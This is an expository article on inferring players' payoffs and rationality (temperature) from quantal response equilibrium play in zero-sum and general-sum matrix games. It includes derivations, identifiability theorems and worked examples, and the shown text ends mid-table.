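# Inferring payoffs and rationality from quantal response equilibrium play in matrix games

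## Noisy players and the inverse question

Inverse game theory tries to recover players' payoffs from their observed behaviour, whereas game theory normally starts with the payoffs and works out how the players will behave. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who watches firms' pricing algorithms respond to one another and wants to know what mixture of profit, market position and caution drives them.

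Inferring payoffs from players' choices requires a theory of how payoffs affect those choices. The classical theory, in which every player always takes a best action, suits this purpose poorly. Quantal response equilibrium (QRE) relaxes it by assuming that players sometimes make mistakes but choose better actions more often than worse ones, and that each player allows for the other's mistakes.

### A small game and a noisy player

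In a matrix game each player picks one of finitely many actions, all at the same time, and a table gives the payoffs. Suppose a thief chooses which of two warehouses to enter and a guard chooses which one to watch. Warehouse 1 holds three crates and warehouse 2 holds one. The thief empties an unwatched warehouse, and loses 1 if the guard is there. These are the thief's payoffs, written Q(a,b) for row a and column b:

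| | Guard watches 1 | Guard watches 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Thief enters 1** | −1 | 3 |
| **Thief enters 2** | 1 | −1 |

The game is zero-sum, meaning the guard loses exactly what the thief gains. A mixed strategy is a list of probabilities, one for each action. The row player has m actions and plays the mixed strategy μ, and the column player has n actions and plays ν. If the guard watches each warehouse half the time, entering warehouse 1 gives the thief an expected payoff of ½ × (−1) + ½ × 3 = 1, and entering warehouse 2 gives an expected payoff of 0.

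A perfectly rational thief who faces this guard enters warehouse 1 every time. A thief who follows the logit response chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(u(a)/τ), where u(a) is the action's expected payoff and τ, the temperature, is a positive number that sets the amount of noise. With two actions this comes to

probability of the better action = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap/τ)),

where the gap is the difference between the two expected payoffs. For the thief the gap is 1. At τ = 0.5 the thief enters warehouse 1 with probability 0.88, and at τ = 5 with probability 0.55, hardly better than a coin toss. The formula contains payoffs only as differences divided by τ. Adding a constant to every payoff therefore changes nothing, and a gap of 10 at τ = 5 produces the same 0.88 as a gap of 1 at τ = 0.5.

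Notation varies. Economists usually write λ = 1/τ and call it precision. *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) draws the logit curve at λ = 2 and λ = 0.2, which correspond to the two temperatures just used. Liao and colleagues write η for 1/τ. Some computer scientists use λ for the temperature itself, so a large λ can mean either a precise player or a random one, depending on the paper.

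*Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) cites experiments on people that put λ between 4 and 16 when payoffs are scaled to run from 0 to 1, which corresponds to a temperature between about 0.06 and 0.25. At λ = 7.6, one of the cited estimates, a person choosing between two actions whose payoffs differ by 0.1 picks the better one 68 per cent of the time.

### Two ways to read the formula

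One interpretation is that the player always takes the action that looks best but perceives the payoffs with noise. Let the perceived payoff of action a be u(a) + τε(a), where the errors ε(a) are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the chance of a draw below x is exp(−e^(−x)). Action a with error x looks best if every other action a′ has an error below x + (u(a) − u(a′))/τ. Multiplying those chances together, averaging over x, and substituting s = e^(−x) gives the integral of exp(−sS) over s from zero to infinity, where S is the sum of exp((u(a′) − u(a))/τ) over all the actions. The integral equals 1/S, which is the logit probability. The errors may be real mistakes, or they may represent motives that the player knows and the observer does not. Goeree and colleagues remark that economists more often have the second in mind.

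In the other reading, the player makes no mistakes but values being unpredictable. The player picks μ to maximise expected payoff plus τ times the entropy H(μ) = −Σ μ(a) log μ(a), a measure of spread that is zero when one action has all the probability and largest when all actions are equally likely. Setting the derivative to zero, subject to the probabilities summing to one, shows that u(a) − τ log μ(a) is the same for every action, so μ(a) is again proportional to exp(u(a)/τ). For the thief at τ = 0.5, the log odds equal 2, which gives the same probability of 0.88.

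This second reading is true of some artificial players. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) note in *Blind Inverse Game Theory* that designers of reinforcement learning systems add an entropy term to stabilise training and encourage exploration. The designer of such a system chooses τ, whereas for a person τ summarises inattention, error and unseen motives. Both readings give the same choice probabilities, so no amount of observed play in a single game can show which is right.

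### The equilibrium

So far the guard's strategy stood still. In a game the guard is also responding, noisily, to the thief. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, defined a quantal response equilibrium as a fixed point of this process, a pair of mixed strategies in which each is the noisy response to the other. They proved that one always exists and fitted the model to data from several experiments. In the logit form, for a zero-sum game, the equilibrium (μ\*, ν\*) satisfies

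μ\*(a) ∝ exp( Σ_b Q(a,b) ν\*(b) / τ ),

ν\*(b) ∝ exp( −Σ_a Q(a,b) μ\*(a) / τ ),

where ∝ means "proportional to" and the minus sign is there because the column player wants Q to be small. Each player's beliefs about the other are correct. The only thing that separates the players from the classical ideal is the noise in their own choices.

Solving the two equations numerically for the thief and the guard gives the following play:

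| Temperature τ | Thief enters 1 | Guard watches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| τ → 0 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 0.1 | 0.346 | 0.677 |
| 1 | 0.466 | 0.689 |
| 10 | 0.521 | 0.528 |
| τ → ∞ | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The first row is the game's Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In the last row, payoffs no longer affect play. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that in any finite game, logit equilibria approach Nash equilibria as the noise vanishes, though they may approach only some of the game's Nash equilibria.

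As the temperature τ increases from zero, the guard's probability of watching warehouse 1 rises from 0.667 to a peak of about 0.70 near τ = 0.6, then falls towards one half. It rises at first because a noisier thief visits the rich warehouse more often, which makes that warehouse more worth watching. An observer therefore cannot estimate the temperature from how far play has moved from Nash equilibrium towards even odds, and has to infer the payoffs and the noise jointly from the equilibrium conditions.

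The table also assumes that both players have the same temperature. Ling, Fang and Kolter (2019), in *Large Scale Learning of Agent Rationality in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, explain this limitation using a symmetric game of rock-paper-scissors in which different wins are worth different amounts. If one player is strong (low temperature) and the other weak, their equilibrium strategies differ. No symmetric payoffs can reproduce that difference with a single temperature.

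### Running it backwards

The inverse problem is to infer the payoffs Q from the strategies μ\* and ν\*. Liao and colleagues assume the observer knows the temperature τ. Virk and colleagues drop that assumption and try to infer Q and τ together.

Assuming Nash equilibrium would remove the temperature parameter, but a Nash equilibrium requires little of the payoffs. Actions that a player mixes between must have equal expected payoffs, and actions that the player avoids must do no better. Suppose an observer sees the thief enter warehouse 1 a third of the time and the guard watch it two thirds of the time. The original table fits this play, and so does the original table multiplied by any number k, even a negative one, with any constant added. With k = −1 the thief dislikes crates and enjoys being caught, yet both players are still indifferent between their actions, so the observed play is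 still a Nash equilibrium. With k = 0 every entry is the same, and Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* that any behaviour is a Nash equilibrium of a game with constant payoffs.

When players best respond exactly, a constant payoff table is consistent with any play. Under the logit response, a constant table leads to uniform play, so any other play rules it out. More generally, the log of the ratio of two choice probabilities equals the difference between the actions' expected payoffs in units of τ, whereas a best response shows only which payoff is larger.

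Wu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a game in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then responds. The follower earns 1 from one action and 0.9 from another, whatever the leader does. A perfectly rational follower never chooses the second action, so an observer learns only that it is worth less than 1. A noisy follower sometimes chooses it, and the frequency shows how much less it is worth. This matters to the leader because one of the leader's actions earns 1.1 when the follower makes the better choice, as a perfectly rational follower always would, and −99 when the follower makes the worse one. At λ = 7.6 the follower makes the worse choice about 32 per cent of the time, so the leader's action loses about 31 on average.

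Nash equilibrium also has practical drawbacks. Ling, Fang and Kolter (2018), in *What Game Are We Playing?*, list three: it often predicts that players will never use an action that real players do use; a zero-sum game can have several Nash equilibria; and a small change in the payoffs can make the equilibrium jump. The jumps matter because many fitting methods adjust the payoffs a little at a time and track how the predicted play changes. In a zero-sum game, logit equilibrium play changes smoothly with the payoffs.

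### Payoffs built from features

Even with noisy play, the observer has many payoffs to estimate if the entries in the payoff table are unrelated. The usual remedy is to assume that payoffs depend on a few measurable quantities. In *Computational Rationalization*, Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2013) describe drivers who choose routes on shared roads. The observer can measure the travel time, distance, average speed and number of intersections that result from everyone's choices, but doesn't know how much each of these matters to a driver.

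Each outcome (a,b) has a known list of d features, φ(a,b), and its payoff is their weighted sum, Q(a,b) = φ(a,b)·θ, where θ is the vector of unknown weights. In the warehouse game, the features could be the number of crates taken and whether the guard catches the thief (1 if so, 0 if not). When the thief enters warehouse 1, the features are (3, 0) if it is unguarded and (0, 1) if the guard is there. The weights θ = (1, −1) reproduce the whole payoff table, so there are two unknown weights to infer instead of four unknown payoffs.

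Both Liao and colleagues and Virk and colleagues build on this assumption, which limits the preferences that θ can represent. If the thief also prefers warehouse 1 because it is closer to home, and distance is not among the features, no choice of θ will capture that preference. Giving every cell its own feature would avoid this risk, but then d would equal the number of cells and the simplification would be lost.

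### One equilibrium, or one set of payoffs?

Papers on this subject often use "unique" for two different claims, neither of which implies the other. The first, which concerns prediction, is that given payoffs and a given temperature lead to only one equilibrium. The second, which concerns inference, is that a given equilibrium could have come from only one set of payoffs.

For zero-sum games the first claim is true. Consider the function

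f(μ,ν) = μᵀQν + τH(μ) − τH(ν),

where μᵀQν is the row player's expected payoff. The row player's logit response maximises f over μ, and the column player's minimises it over ν. A QRE is therefore a saddle point, a pair at which both hold at once. Entropy is strictly concave, which makes f strictly concave in μ and strictly convex in ν, so each player has exactly one best choice against any strategy of the other.

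Now suppose there were two saddle points, (μ₁,ν₁) and (μ₂,ν₂). Switching one strategy at a time gives

f(μ₁,ν₁) ≤ f(μ₁,ν₂) ≤ f(μ₂,ν₂) ≤ f(μ₂,ν₁) ≤ f(μ₁,ν₁).

The chain begins and ends with the same term, so all its terms are equal. Then μ₁ and μ₂ both maximise f against ν₁. Only one strategy can do that, so μ₁ = μ₂. The same argument shows that ν₁ = ν₂.

Outside zero-sum games, a QRE may not be unique, though some papers state uniqueness without this restriction. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes QREs as unique for a given reward function, unlike the Nash equilibria of general-sum games (games in which one player's gain need not be the other's loss). *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise presents entropy regularisation, which adds the entropy term, as a way to obtain a unique equilibrium.

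Enough noise produces a single logit equilibrium, but a little noise can leave several, as in a coordination game that Goeree and colleagues analyse. Two players each choose high or low effort. Both earn 1.2 if both choose high, a player who chooses high alone earns 0.2, and a player who chooses low earns 0.6 whatever the other does. If the other player chooses high with probability p, the gain from choosing high too is p − 0.4, so a symmetric logit equilibrium must satisfy p = 1/(1 + exp(−(p − 0.4)/τ)), where τ is the noise level. At τ = 0.1 there are three solutions, at about 0.02, 0.33 and 0.997. At τ = 1 there is only one, near 0.53.

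*Inverse Matrix Games with Unique Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Yu, Salfity and colleagues, 2022) gives a condition that guarantees a single logit equilibrium at every temperature, for any number of players. The paper uses costs instead of payoffs, and its λ is the temperature τ. The vector x contains all the players' strategies, and the costs of all their actions are b + Cx, where b is a fixed vector and C a matrix. The equilibrium is unique if each player's own block of C is symmetric and C + Cᵀ is positive semidefinite, meaning that vᵀ(C + Cᵀ)v ≥ 0 for every vector v. Roughly, the condition excludes games in which players lower one another's costs by moving together, as in the effort game.

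In an ordinary two-player matrix game, the condition holds only if the game is zero-sum. A player's cost in such a game does not depend on that player's own mixing probabilities, so the diagonal blocks of C are zero. A positive semidefinite matrix with zeros on its diagonal is zero everywhere, which forces one player's cost table to be the negative of the other's. The condition can cover other games when a player's own probabilities enter the cost or when there are more than two players. It is not necessary for a unique equilibrium, since the effort game at τ = 1 violates it and still has only one.

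Yu and colleagues mainly study design, despite the word "inverse" in their title. They start from behaviour that somebody wants, such as vehicles avoiding collisions or a fair division of resources, and compute costs, in effect tolls and subsidies, that make it the only equilibrium. A designer can use any payoff table that works, but an observer wants the one the players actually had. A general table has mn unknown entries, while the equilibrium conditions can be rewritten as only m + n − 2 linear equations. Ling and colleagues concluded in 2018 that, without a compact description of the payoffs, infinitely many tables lead to exactly the same play. The game between the thief and the guard gives two equations, for either four unknown payoffs or two unknown weights.

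## Turning the equilibrium conditions into linear equations

The two equations for the thief and the guard come from a short calculation that works in any zero-sum matrix game. It starts from the row player's logit formula, with the denominator written out:

μ(a) = exp(Q(a,·)ν/τ) / Z, where Z = Σ_a′ exp(Q(a′,·)ν/τ).

Here Q(a,·) is row a of the payoff table, so Q(a,·)ν is the expected payoff of action a against ν. From here on, μ and ν without stars are the equilibrium strategies that the observer sees. The normalising sum Z makes the probabilities add up to one. It is awkward to work with because every payoff in the table appears inside it, but it is the same for every action, and dividing μ(a) by μ(1) cancels it:

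μ(a)/μ(1) = exp(Q(a,·)ν/τ) / exp(Q(1,·)ν/τ) = exp((Q(a,·) − Q(1,·))ν/τ).

Taking logarithms and multiplying by τ gives

(Q(a,·) − Q(1,·))ν = τ log(μ(a)/μ(1)), for a = 2, …, m.

The left side is the average gain from playing action a instead of action 1. The right side measures how much more often the player chooses a than action 1, converted into units of payoff by the temperature.

For the column player, whose formula has a minus sign in the exponent, the same three steps lead to

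(Q(·,1) − Q(·,b))ᵀμ = τ log(ν(b)/ν(1)), for b = 2, …, n,

where Q(·,b) is column b of the table. Column 1 now comes first in the difference, since the column player gains from switching to b whatever the switch saves.

Liao and colleagues set up this system for zero-sum games in work presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. They multiply the column player's equations by −1, which doesn't change the solutions. Virk and colleagues credit them with the system but use the signs given here.

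The row player supplies m − 1 equations and the column player n − 1, for a total of m + n − 2. Each player supplies one fewer equation than they have actions because the probabilities sum to one, so the others determine the last. Two players with ten actions each give 18 equations for 100 payoffs. Observing the same game for longer makes the estimates of the strategies more accurate but adds no equations.

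Comparing each action with action 1 is a convention. Bland and Turocy (2024), in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*, compare each action with the next one in the list. Their equations can be added up to get the ones above, or recovered by subtracting the ones above from one another.

### Why the equations are exact

In applied mathematics, turning a nonlinear problem into a linear one usually means approximating a curve by a straight line near some point. There is no such approximation here, and every step can be reversed. Exponentiating the equations brings back the probability ratios, and the ratios, together with the requirement that probabilities sum to one, bring back the logit formulas. A payoff table and a temperature therefore satisfy all m + n − 2 equations if and only if the observed strategies are a QRE of that game at that temperature. The logarithms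 always exist, because at any positive temperature the logit response gives every action some probability. (A finite sample may still miss a rare action altogether.)

The equations are nonlinear in the strategies μ and ν, because each strategy appears inside a logarithm in one set of equations and as weights in the other. To predict play in the thief and guard game, we knew the payoffs and had to solve for μ and ν numerically. An observer instead knows the strategies and wants to find Q and τ. The logarithms and weights are then known numbers, and the equations are linear in Q and τ.

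When play is observed, the equilibrium conditions are linear in the payoffs and the temperature τ. The payoffs and τ are on opposite sides of each equation, each multiplied by known numbers, so dividing by τ gives a linear system for the payoffs in units of τ. Virk and colleagues call the system bilinear, but that term describes equations in which two unknowns are multiplied together, and the payoffs and temperature are not.

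This means the method takes little computation. The design procedure of Yu and colleagues starts from a score for how desirable each pattern of play is, and searches for costs whose equilibrium scores well. Each time it adjusts the costs, it has to solve for the new equilibrium and then work out how that equilibrium would move if the costs changed slightly. The search can also stop at a local optimum. An observer who already has the equilibrium only needs to solve the linear equations once.

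### From payoffs to feature weights

With features, Q(a,b) = φ(a,b)·θ, and the row player's equation for action a becomes

[ Σ_b ν(b) (φ(a,b) − φ(1,b)) ]·θ = τ log(μ(a)/μ(1)).

The bracket is a list of d numbers, one for each feature. Each number is the average change in that feature when the row player switches from action 1 to action a and the opponent plays ν. These lists form the first m − 1 rows of the system matrix X. The remaining n − 1 rows come from the column player:

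Σ_a μ(a) (φ(a,1) − φ(a,b)), for b = 2, …, n.

The log-ratio vector y contains log(μ(a)/μ(1)) for the row player's actions, followed by log(ν(b)/ν(1)) for the column player's. The whole set of equilibrium conditions is then

Xθ = τy.

The warehouse game makes a convenient test, because its payoffs are known. At τ = 1 the thief enters warehouse 1 with probability 0.466 and the guard watches it with probability 0.689. With crates and catches as the features, those probabilities give the following system, in which the two middle columns are X and the last is y:

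| Equation | Crates | Catches | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Thief, 2 against 1** | −0.244 | −0.378 | 0.136 |
| **Guard, 2 against 1** | −0.864 | −0.068 | −0.795 |

The first row comes from comparing the thief's payoffs when switching from warehouse 1 to warehouse 2. Warehouse 1 yields three crates when the guard is away, or 0.311 × 3 = 0.933 crates on average. Warehouse 2 yields one crate when the guard is away, or 0.689 × 1 = 0.689 on average, so switching loses 0.244 crates. Switching also lowers the chance of being caught from 0.689 to 0.311, a change of −0.378. The thief enters warehouse 2 slightly more often, so the drop in risk must be worth more to the thief than the lost crates.

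Solving the two equations gives weights of 1.00 on crates and −1.01 on being caught, in units of the temperature. The true values are 1 and −1. The small difference is only because the probabilities used here are given to three decimal places.

### An example with unknown payoffs

Now take a zero-sum game with two actions for each player in which the observer does not know the payoffs, only where they can be other than zero:

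| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | θ₁ | 0 |
| **Row 2** | 0 | θ₂ |

The row player chooses row 1 with probability 0.4 and row 2 with probability 0.6, so μ = (0.4, 0.6). The column player's strategy is ν = (0.3, 0.7).

Against ν, row 1 earns 0.3θ₁ on average and row 2 earns 0.7θ₂. The row player's equation is therefore −0.3θ₁ + 0.7θ₂ = τ log(0.6/0.4). Against μ, column 1 costs the column player 0.4θ₁ and column 2 costs 0.6θ₂, so the column player's equation is 0.4θ₁ − 0.6θ₂ = τ log(0.7/0.3). Dividing both by τ and writing β for θ/τ gives

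−0.3β₁ + 0.7β₂ = 0.405,

0.4β₁ − 0.6β₂ = 0.847.

Adding four times the first equation to three times the second eliminates β₁ and gives β₂ ≈ 4.16. Substituting this into the second equation gives β₁ ≈ 8.36.

The logit formulas confirm the answer. In units of the temperature, row 1 earns 0.3 × 8.36 ≈ 2.51 and row 2 earns 0.7 × 4.16 ≈ 2.91. The gap before rounding is 0.405, and exp(0.405) ≈ 1.5, which is the observed ratio of 0.6 to 0.4. The column player loses about 3.35 in column 1 and 2.50 in column 2. That gap is 0.847, and exp(0.847) ≈ 2.33, which is the ratio of 0.7 to 0.3. A zero-sum game has only one logit equilibrium at a given temperature, so the observed play is the only play these payoffs predict.

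The row player picks row 2 more often, even though the prize in row 1 is about twice as large. Row 1 is less attractive only because the column player, who has to pay the larger prize, usually avoids column 1. Inferring the player's values directly from the choice frequencies would therefore rank the two prizes in the wrong order.

The calculation determines β but not the payoffs and τ separately. The payoffs could be 8.36 and 4.16 with τ = 1, or 0.836 and 0.416 with τ = 0.1, and choosing between them requires information from outside the game. The solution is also sensitive to small errors in the observed frequencies because the two equations describe nearly parallel lines.

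### When the players' interests are not opposed

The derivation used the zero-sum assumption only to write both players' payoffs with the same table. In a general-sum game the row player has a payoff table U and a temperature τ₁, and the column player has a table V and a temperature τ₂. The same steps give

(U(a,·) − U(1,·))ν = τ₁ log(μ(a)/μ(1)),

(V(·,b) − V(·,1))ᵀμ = τ₂ log(ν(b)/ν(1)).

The second line has no reversed sign because V records what the column player earns. The first line contains only the row player's payoffs and temperature, and the second only the column player's. The problem therefore splits into two separate logit choice problems, in which the opponent's strategy is a known probability distribution.

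The same is true of the follower studied by Wu and colleagues. Its response to one known leader strategy yields at most n − 1 equations, all about the follower's own payoffs.

The only strategic element left in the equations is an assumption about beliefs. The row player's choices depend on what that player expects the opponent to do, which the observer cannot see. Bland and Turocy explain that observed frequencies can stand in for these expectations because players in a QRE have correct beliefs, so the row player expects the column player's actual frequencies. If the row player's beliefs were wrong, the equations would use the wrong probabilities, and the error would carry over into the inferred payoffs.

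In the two-by-two example, the split leaves the payoffs undetermined. Without the zero-sum assumption, the row player's behaviour gives only one equation for the row player's two prizes, −0.3β₁ + 0.7β₂ = 0.405. The pair (8.36, 4.16) satisfies it, as do (1, 1.01) and every other point on the same line. The column player's behaviour gives another line, for the amounts the column player stands to lose. The two lines concern the same two numbers only under the zero-sum assumption, and the solution is then the point where they cross.

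More generally, the row player's equations do not change if the row player receives a bonus whenever the opponent plays a particular column, because the bonus is the same for every row. In a zero-sum game the column player loses that amount and will tend to avoid the column, so the bonus does affect the column player's equations.

This result also depends on the assumption that both players have the same temperature. If the column player in the example had twice the row player's temperature, the right side of the second equation would double, and the ratio of the first prize to the second would be 2.13 instead of 2.01.

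### One missing payoff

A single equation is enough to find one unknown payoff, even in a general-sum game, if the temperature and all the other payoffs are known. Noti (2021), in *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics*, solves the row player's equation for one hidden payoff in a game where each player has two actions. In one game from an experiment with human players that Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura reported in 2008, the row player chose between Up and Down, and the column player between Left and Right. Up earned the row player 10 against Left and 0 against Right. Down earned 9 against Left and 10 against Right. The participants played Up 7.9 per cent of the time and Left 69.0 per cent.

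Suppose the observer does not know that Up earns 10 against Left, and calls this payoff x. Up then earns 0.69x on average, and Down earns 0.69 × 9 + 0.31 × 10 = 9.31. The log of the odds of Up to Down is −2.46. Noti uses λ = 1.05, the value that best fitted Selten and Chmura's games taken together, so the equation is 0.69x − 9.31 = −2.46/1.05. The solution is x ≈ 10.1, very close to the true value, but λ was fitted using every payoff, including the one treated here as unknown.

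The two players' payoffs in this game always add up to 18, so it can be treated as zero-sum here. An observer who knew that could also find x from the column player's equation, which reduces to 0.921 − 0.079x = 0.762 and gives x ≈ 2.0. If the participants had been playing an exact QRE at λ = 1.05, this would have matched the estimate from the row player's equation. The column player's equation gives such a poor estimate because the row player hardly ever chose Up. This leaves x with a weight of only 0.079, so a modest misfit in the column player's behaviour produces a large error in x. Combining the two players' equations adds information if the model is right, but if it is wrong, one player's departure from the model can spoil an estimate that would have been nearly right using the other player's behaviour alone.

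### An older practice in econometrics

Economists used observed choice probabilities in models of behaviour long before anyone applied the idea to zero-sum matrix games. In *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, Hotz and Miller (1993) studied single decision-makers who plan ahead. They first estimated how often people make each choice in each situation, then estimated the model's parameters using those estimates in place of the true probabilities.

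*Estimating Static Models of Strategic Interaction* (Bajari, Hong and colleagues, 2006) follows the same order of steps for games, and credits Hotz and Miller with the key observation that choice probabilities can be converted back into differences in expected payoff. In one example, airlines decide whether to serve an airport. Each airline's profit depends on the size of the city, its own costs and how many rivals enter, plus a private shock that only the airline sees. The economist first estimates how often each airline enters markets of a given kind, then uses those frequencies as the rivals' expectations about that airline and fits an ordinary logit model to each airline's decision. Bajari and colleagues also write payoffs as features times unknown weights. They fix the spread of the private shocks in advance, so their model has no τ. In the notation used here, they estimate β.

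They have the same shortage of equations. With two players and three actions each, setting the payoffs of one action to zero for each player still leaves 12 unknown payoffs, and there are only four log-ratio equations. Their main remedy is to find circumstances that change one player's payoffs but not the other's.

Work on games that unfold over time also uses linear systems. Pesendorfer and Schmidt-Dengler (2003), in *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games*, reduced the question of whether firms' behaviour reveals their profits to whether a system of linear equations has a solution. Sanches, Silva Junior and Srisuma (2014), in *Ordinary Least Squares Estimation of a Dynamic Game Model*, showed that least squares, the standard way of fitting a line to data, can estimate such a game when payoffs are linear in the unknown weights. Liao and colleagues add the zero-sum structure, which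 combines both players' equations into one system for a single payoff table.

Bland and Turocy examine what can go wrong with this practice when play is not exactly in equilibrium. They compare two ways of estimating λ in games whose payoffs are known. One solves for the equilibrium at each λ and keeps the λ whose equilibrium fits the data best. The other, which they trace to a 2005 paper by Patrick Bajari and Ali Hortaçsu, computes expected payoffs from the observed frequencies and fits a logit response to them. Bland and Turocy prove that the two methods give the same answer if the observed frequencies are exactly a logit equilibrium. Otherwise, the two estimates can disagree completely.

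Their clearest case is Jack Ochs's 1995 experiment. The row player earned 4 for Up against Left and 1 for Down against Right, and the column player earned 1 in the other two cells. In the last four periods, participants played Up 45.5 per cent of the time and Left 28.5 per cent. Against those frequencies, Up was worth 1.14 to the row player and Down 0.72, while Left was worth 0.55 to the column player and Right 0.46. Both players chose the better action less than half the time, which no positive temperature can explain. The method based on observed frequencies therefore gives an estimate of λ = 0, meaning that players choose each action with equal probability. The other method gives an infinite λ, because play was close to the game's Nash equilibrium, in which the row player plays Up half the time and the column player plays Left a fifth of the time.

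The conflict arises because players at a mixed Nash equilibrium are indifferent between their actions, so near such an equilibrium a small shift in the opponent's frequencies is enough to change which action is better. The linear system Xθ = τy also uses observed frequencies to compute expected payoffs, so the same reversal can affect it when the players are nearly rational.

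## When payoffs and temperature are uniquely determined

With unlimited data, an observer would know the strategies μ and ν exactly and could compute X and y without error. The observer could then narrow the payoffs and temperature to the pairs (θ, τ) that satisfy the exact system Xθ = τy. If there is only one such pair, play uniquely determines the payoffs and the temperature.

### When the observer knows the temperature

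When τ is known, only the d weights in θ are unknown. Liao and colleagues prove that exactly one θ is then consistent with the equilibrium if and only if X has rank d, meaning that no column of X is a weighted sum of the others.

If θ and θ′ both satisfy the equations, subtracting one set from the other gives X(θ − θ′) = 0, so θ − θ′ lies in the null space of X. If X has rank d, the null space contains only the zero vector, and θ = θ′. If the rank is lower, the null space contains some nonzero ξ, and θ + ξ also satisfies the equations. Since the equations are equivalent to the equilibrium conditions, players with weights θ + ξ would play exactly as players with weights θ do.

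X has m + n − 2 rows, and a matrix's rank cannot exceed its number of rows, so the condition requires d ≤ m + n − 2. For example, if two players have ten actions each, their play can uniquely determine at most 18 weights.

X can lack full column rank even when there are few enough features. A feature that takes the same value in every outcome gives X a column of zeros. If one feature counts stolen crates and another records their total weight, and all crates weigh the same, the two columns are proportional. An observer can spot both problems from the list of features before anyone plays.

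Other failures depend on the play itself. In the two-by-two example with prizes θ₁ and θ₂, the system matrix is

| Equation | θ₁ | θ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player, 2 against 1** | −ν(1) | ν(2) |
| **Column player, 2 against 1** | μ(1) | −μ(2) |

The matrix has determinant ν(1)μ(2) − ν(2)μ(1) = ν(1) − μ(1), so it has rank 2 unless both players choose their first action with the same probability. With μ(1) = 0.4 and ν(1) = 0.3, the determinant is −0.1, which is close to zero, so the two equations describe nearly parallel lines.

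Suppose both players choose their first action with the same probability p. Adding the two equations then cancels their left sides and leaves 0 = 2 log((1 − p)/p), which is true only at p = ½. So in this game the rank condition fails only when both players choose each action half the time.

Here the rank condition fails exactly when the players explore as evenly as possible. This fits poorly with the intuition Liao and colleagues offer, that some weights may remain undetermined if the players don't explore their actions enough. The observer learns about payoffs from differences in how often players choose their actions, so it is not enough for players to try every action.

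### Careful players and large stakes

When the observer does not know τ, the scale ambiguity arises. If (θ, τ) satisfies Xθ = τy, then so does (kθ, kτ) for every positive k, because both sides are multiplied by k.

A careful player with little at stake behaves exactly like a careless player with a lot at stake. For example, the thief at τ = 0.5 plays the same way as a thief at τ = 50 whose payoffs are 100 for each crate and −100 for being caught. Virk and colleagues regard this ambiguity as the main obstacle to inferring payoffs when nobody knows how rational the players are.

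*Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2013) points out that multiplying the payoffs alone changes play. Play stays the same only if the temperature is multiplied by the same factor.

Temperature measures noise in the same units as the payoffs, so restating payoffs in cents instead of dollars multiplies both by 100. The precision λ = 1/τ has the inverse units, so multiplying all payoffs by s divides the fitted λ by s, as *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) points out. An estimate of λ is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the payoffs used to fit it. The paper fits λ to language models' choices using a stylised payoff table, which includes a bonus of 2 for bluffing that the actual game did not include. For this reason, it does not compare its λ with estimates for people.

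The ambiguity remains however long we watch the players, even if we also watch them in other games with the same features and temperature. Each new game adds equations of the form Xθ = τy, which (kθ, kτ) also satisfies. Such play can identify at most the ratio β = θ/τ, the payoff weights in units of the temperature. Dividing the system by τ gives Xβ = y, so play identifies β if and only if X has rank d, by the earlier proof with β in place of θ.

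### The theorem for a known length

To separate θ from τ, the observer needs a normalisation, an outside fact or convention that fixes the scale. Virk and colleagues assume that the observer knows ‖θ‖, the length of θ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and set it to 1.

Their theorem states that, with ‖θ‖ = 1, the equilibrium determines the pair (θ, τ) uniquely if and only if

- X has rank d, and
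- play is not uniform, meaning that y ≠ 0.

The entries of y are the log-ratios of the choice probabilities, so y = 0 exactly when each player chooses all actions equally often.

Suppose first that both conditions hold. When X has rank d, the matrix X⁺ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ exists and undoes X, in the sense that X⁺X is the identity matrix. Multiplying both sides of Xθ = τy by X⁺ gives

θ = τX⁺y.

The vector X⁺y is β. It cannot be zero, because θ would then be zero too and could not have length 1. Taking lengths on both sides gives 1 = τ‖X⁺y‖, and therefore

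τ = 1/‖X⁺y‖ and θ = X⁺y/‖X⁺y‖.

There is no freedom left in either quantity. If the known length is C instead of 1, both answers are C times as large.

Now suppose that X has rank below d, and take a vector ξ ≠ 0 with Xξ = 0. For any small number ε, the vector θ + εξ satisfies the equations at the same temperature τ, but its length L may differ from 1. Dividing both the vector and the temperature by L gives a new pair,

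θ′ = (θ + εξ)/L and τ′ = τ/L,

which satisfies the equations and has the required length. If ξ points in a different direction from θ, then θ′ differs from θ. If ξ is a multiple of θ, then θ′ equals θ, but L is not 1 and so τ′ differs from τ. The solution is not unique in either case. The published proof asserts that θ′ always differs from θ, which overlooks the parallel case, but the theorem survives because the temperature changes instead.

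The second condition is redundant. If X had rank d and y were zero, the equations would become Xθ = 0, whose only solution is θ = 0, and that contradicts ‖θ‖ = 1. Full rank therefore implies that play is not uniform. Virk and colleagues reach the same contradiction in their proof and call the case infeasible, but they still list non-uniform play as a separate requirement.

If the observer already knows the payoffs and wants only the temperature, non-uniform play is enough. The only unknown in the equations Xθ = τy is then τ, and they determine it if and only if y ≠ 0, whatever the rank of X. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* states the condition in terms of payoffs: choice data identify λ when the actions have distinct expected payoffs.

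### Choosing the scale

The two-by-two example gave β = (8.36, 4.16). Its length is 9.34, so the theorem gives τ = 1/9.34 ≈ 0.107 and θ ≈ (0.895, 0.446). Other outside facts lead to other answers from the same play:

| What the observer knows or assumes | θ₁ | θ₂ | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
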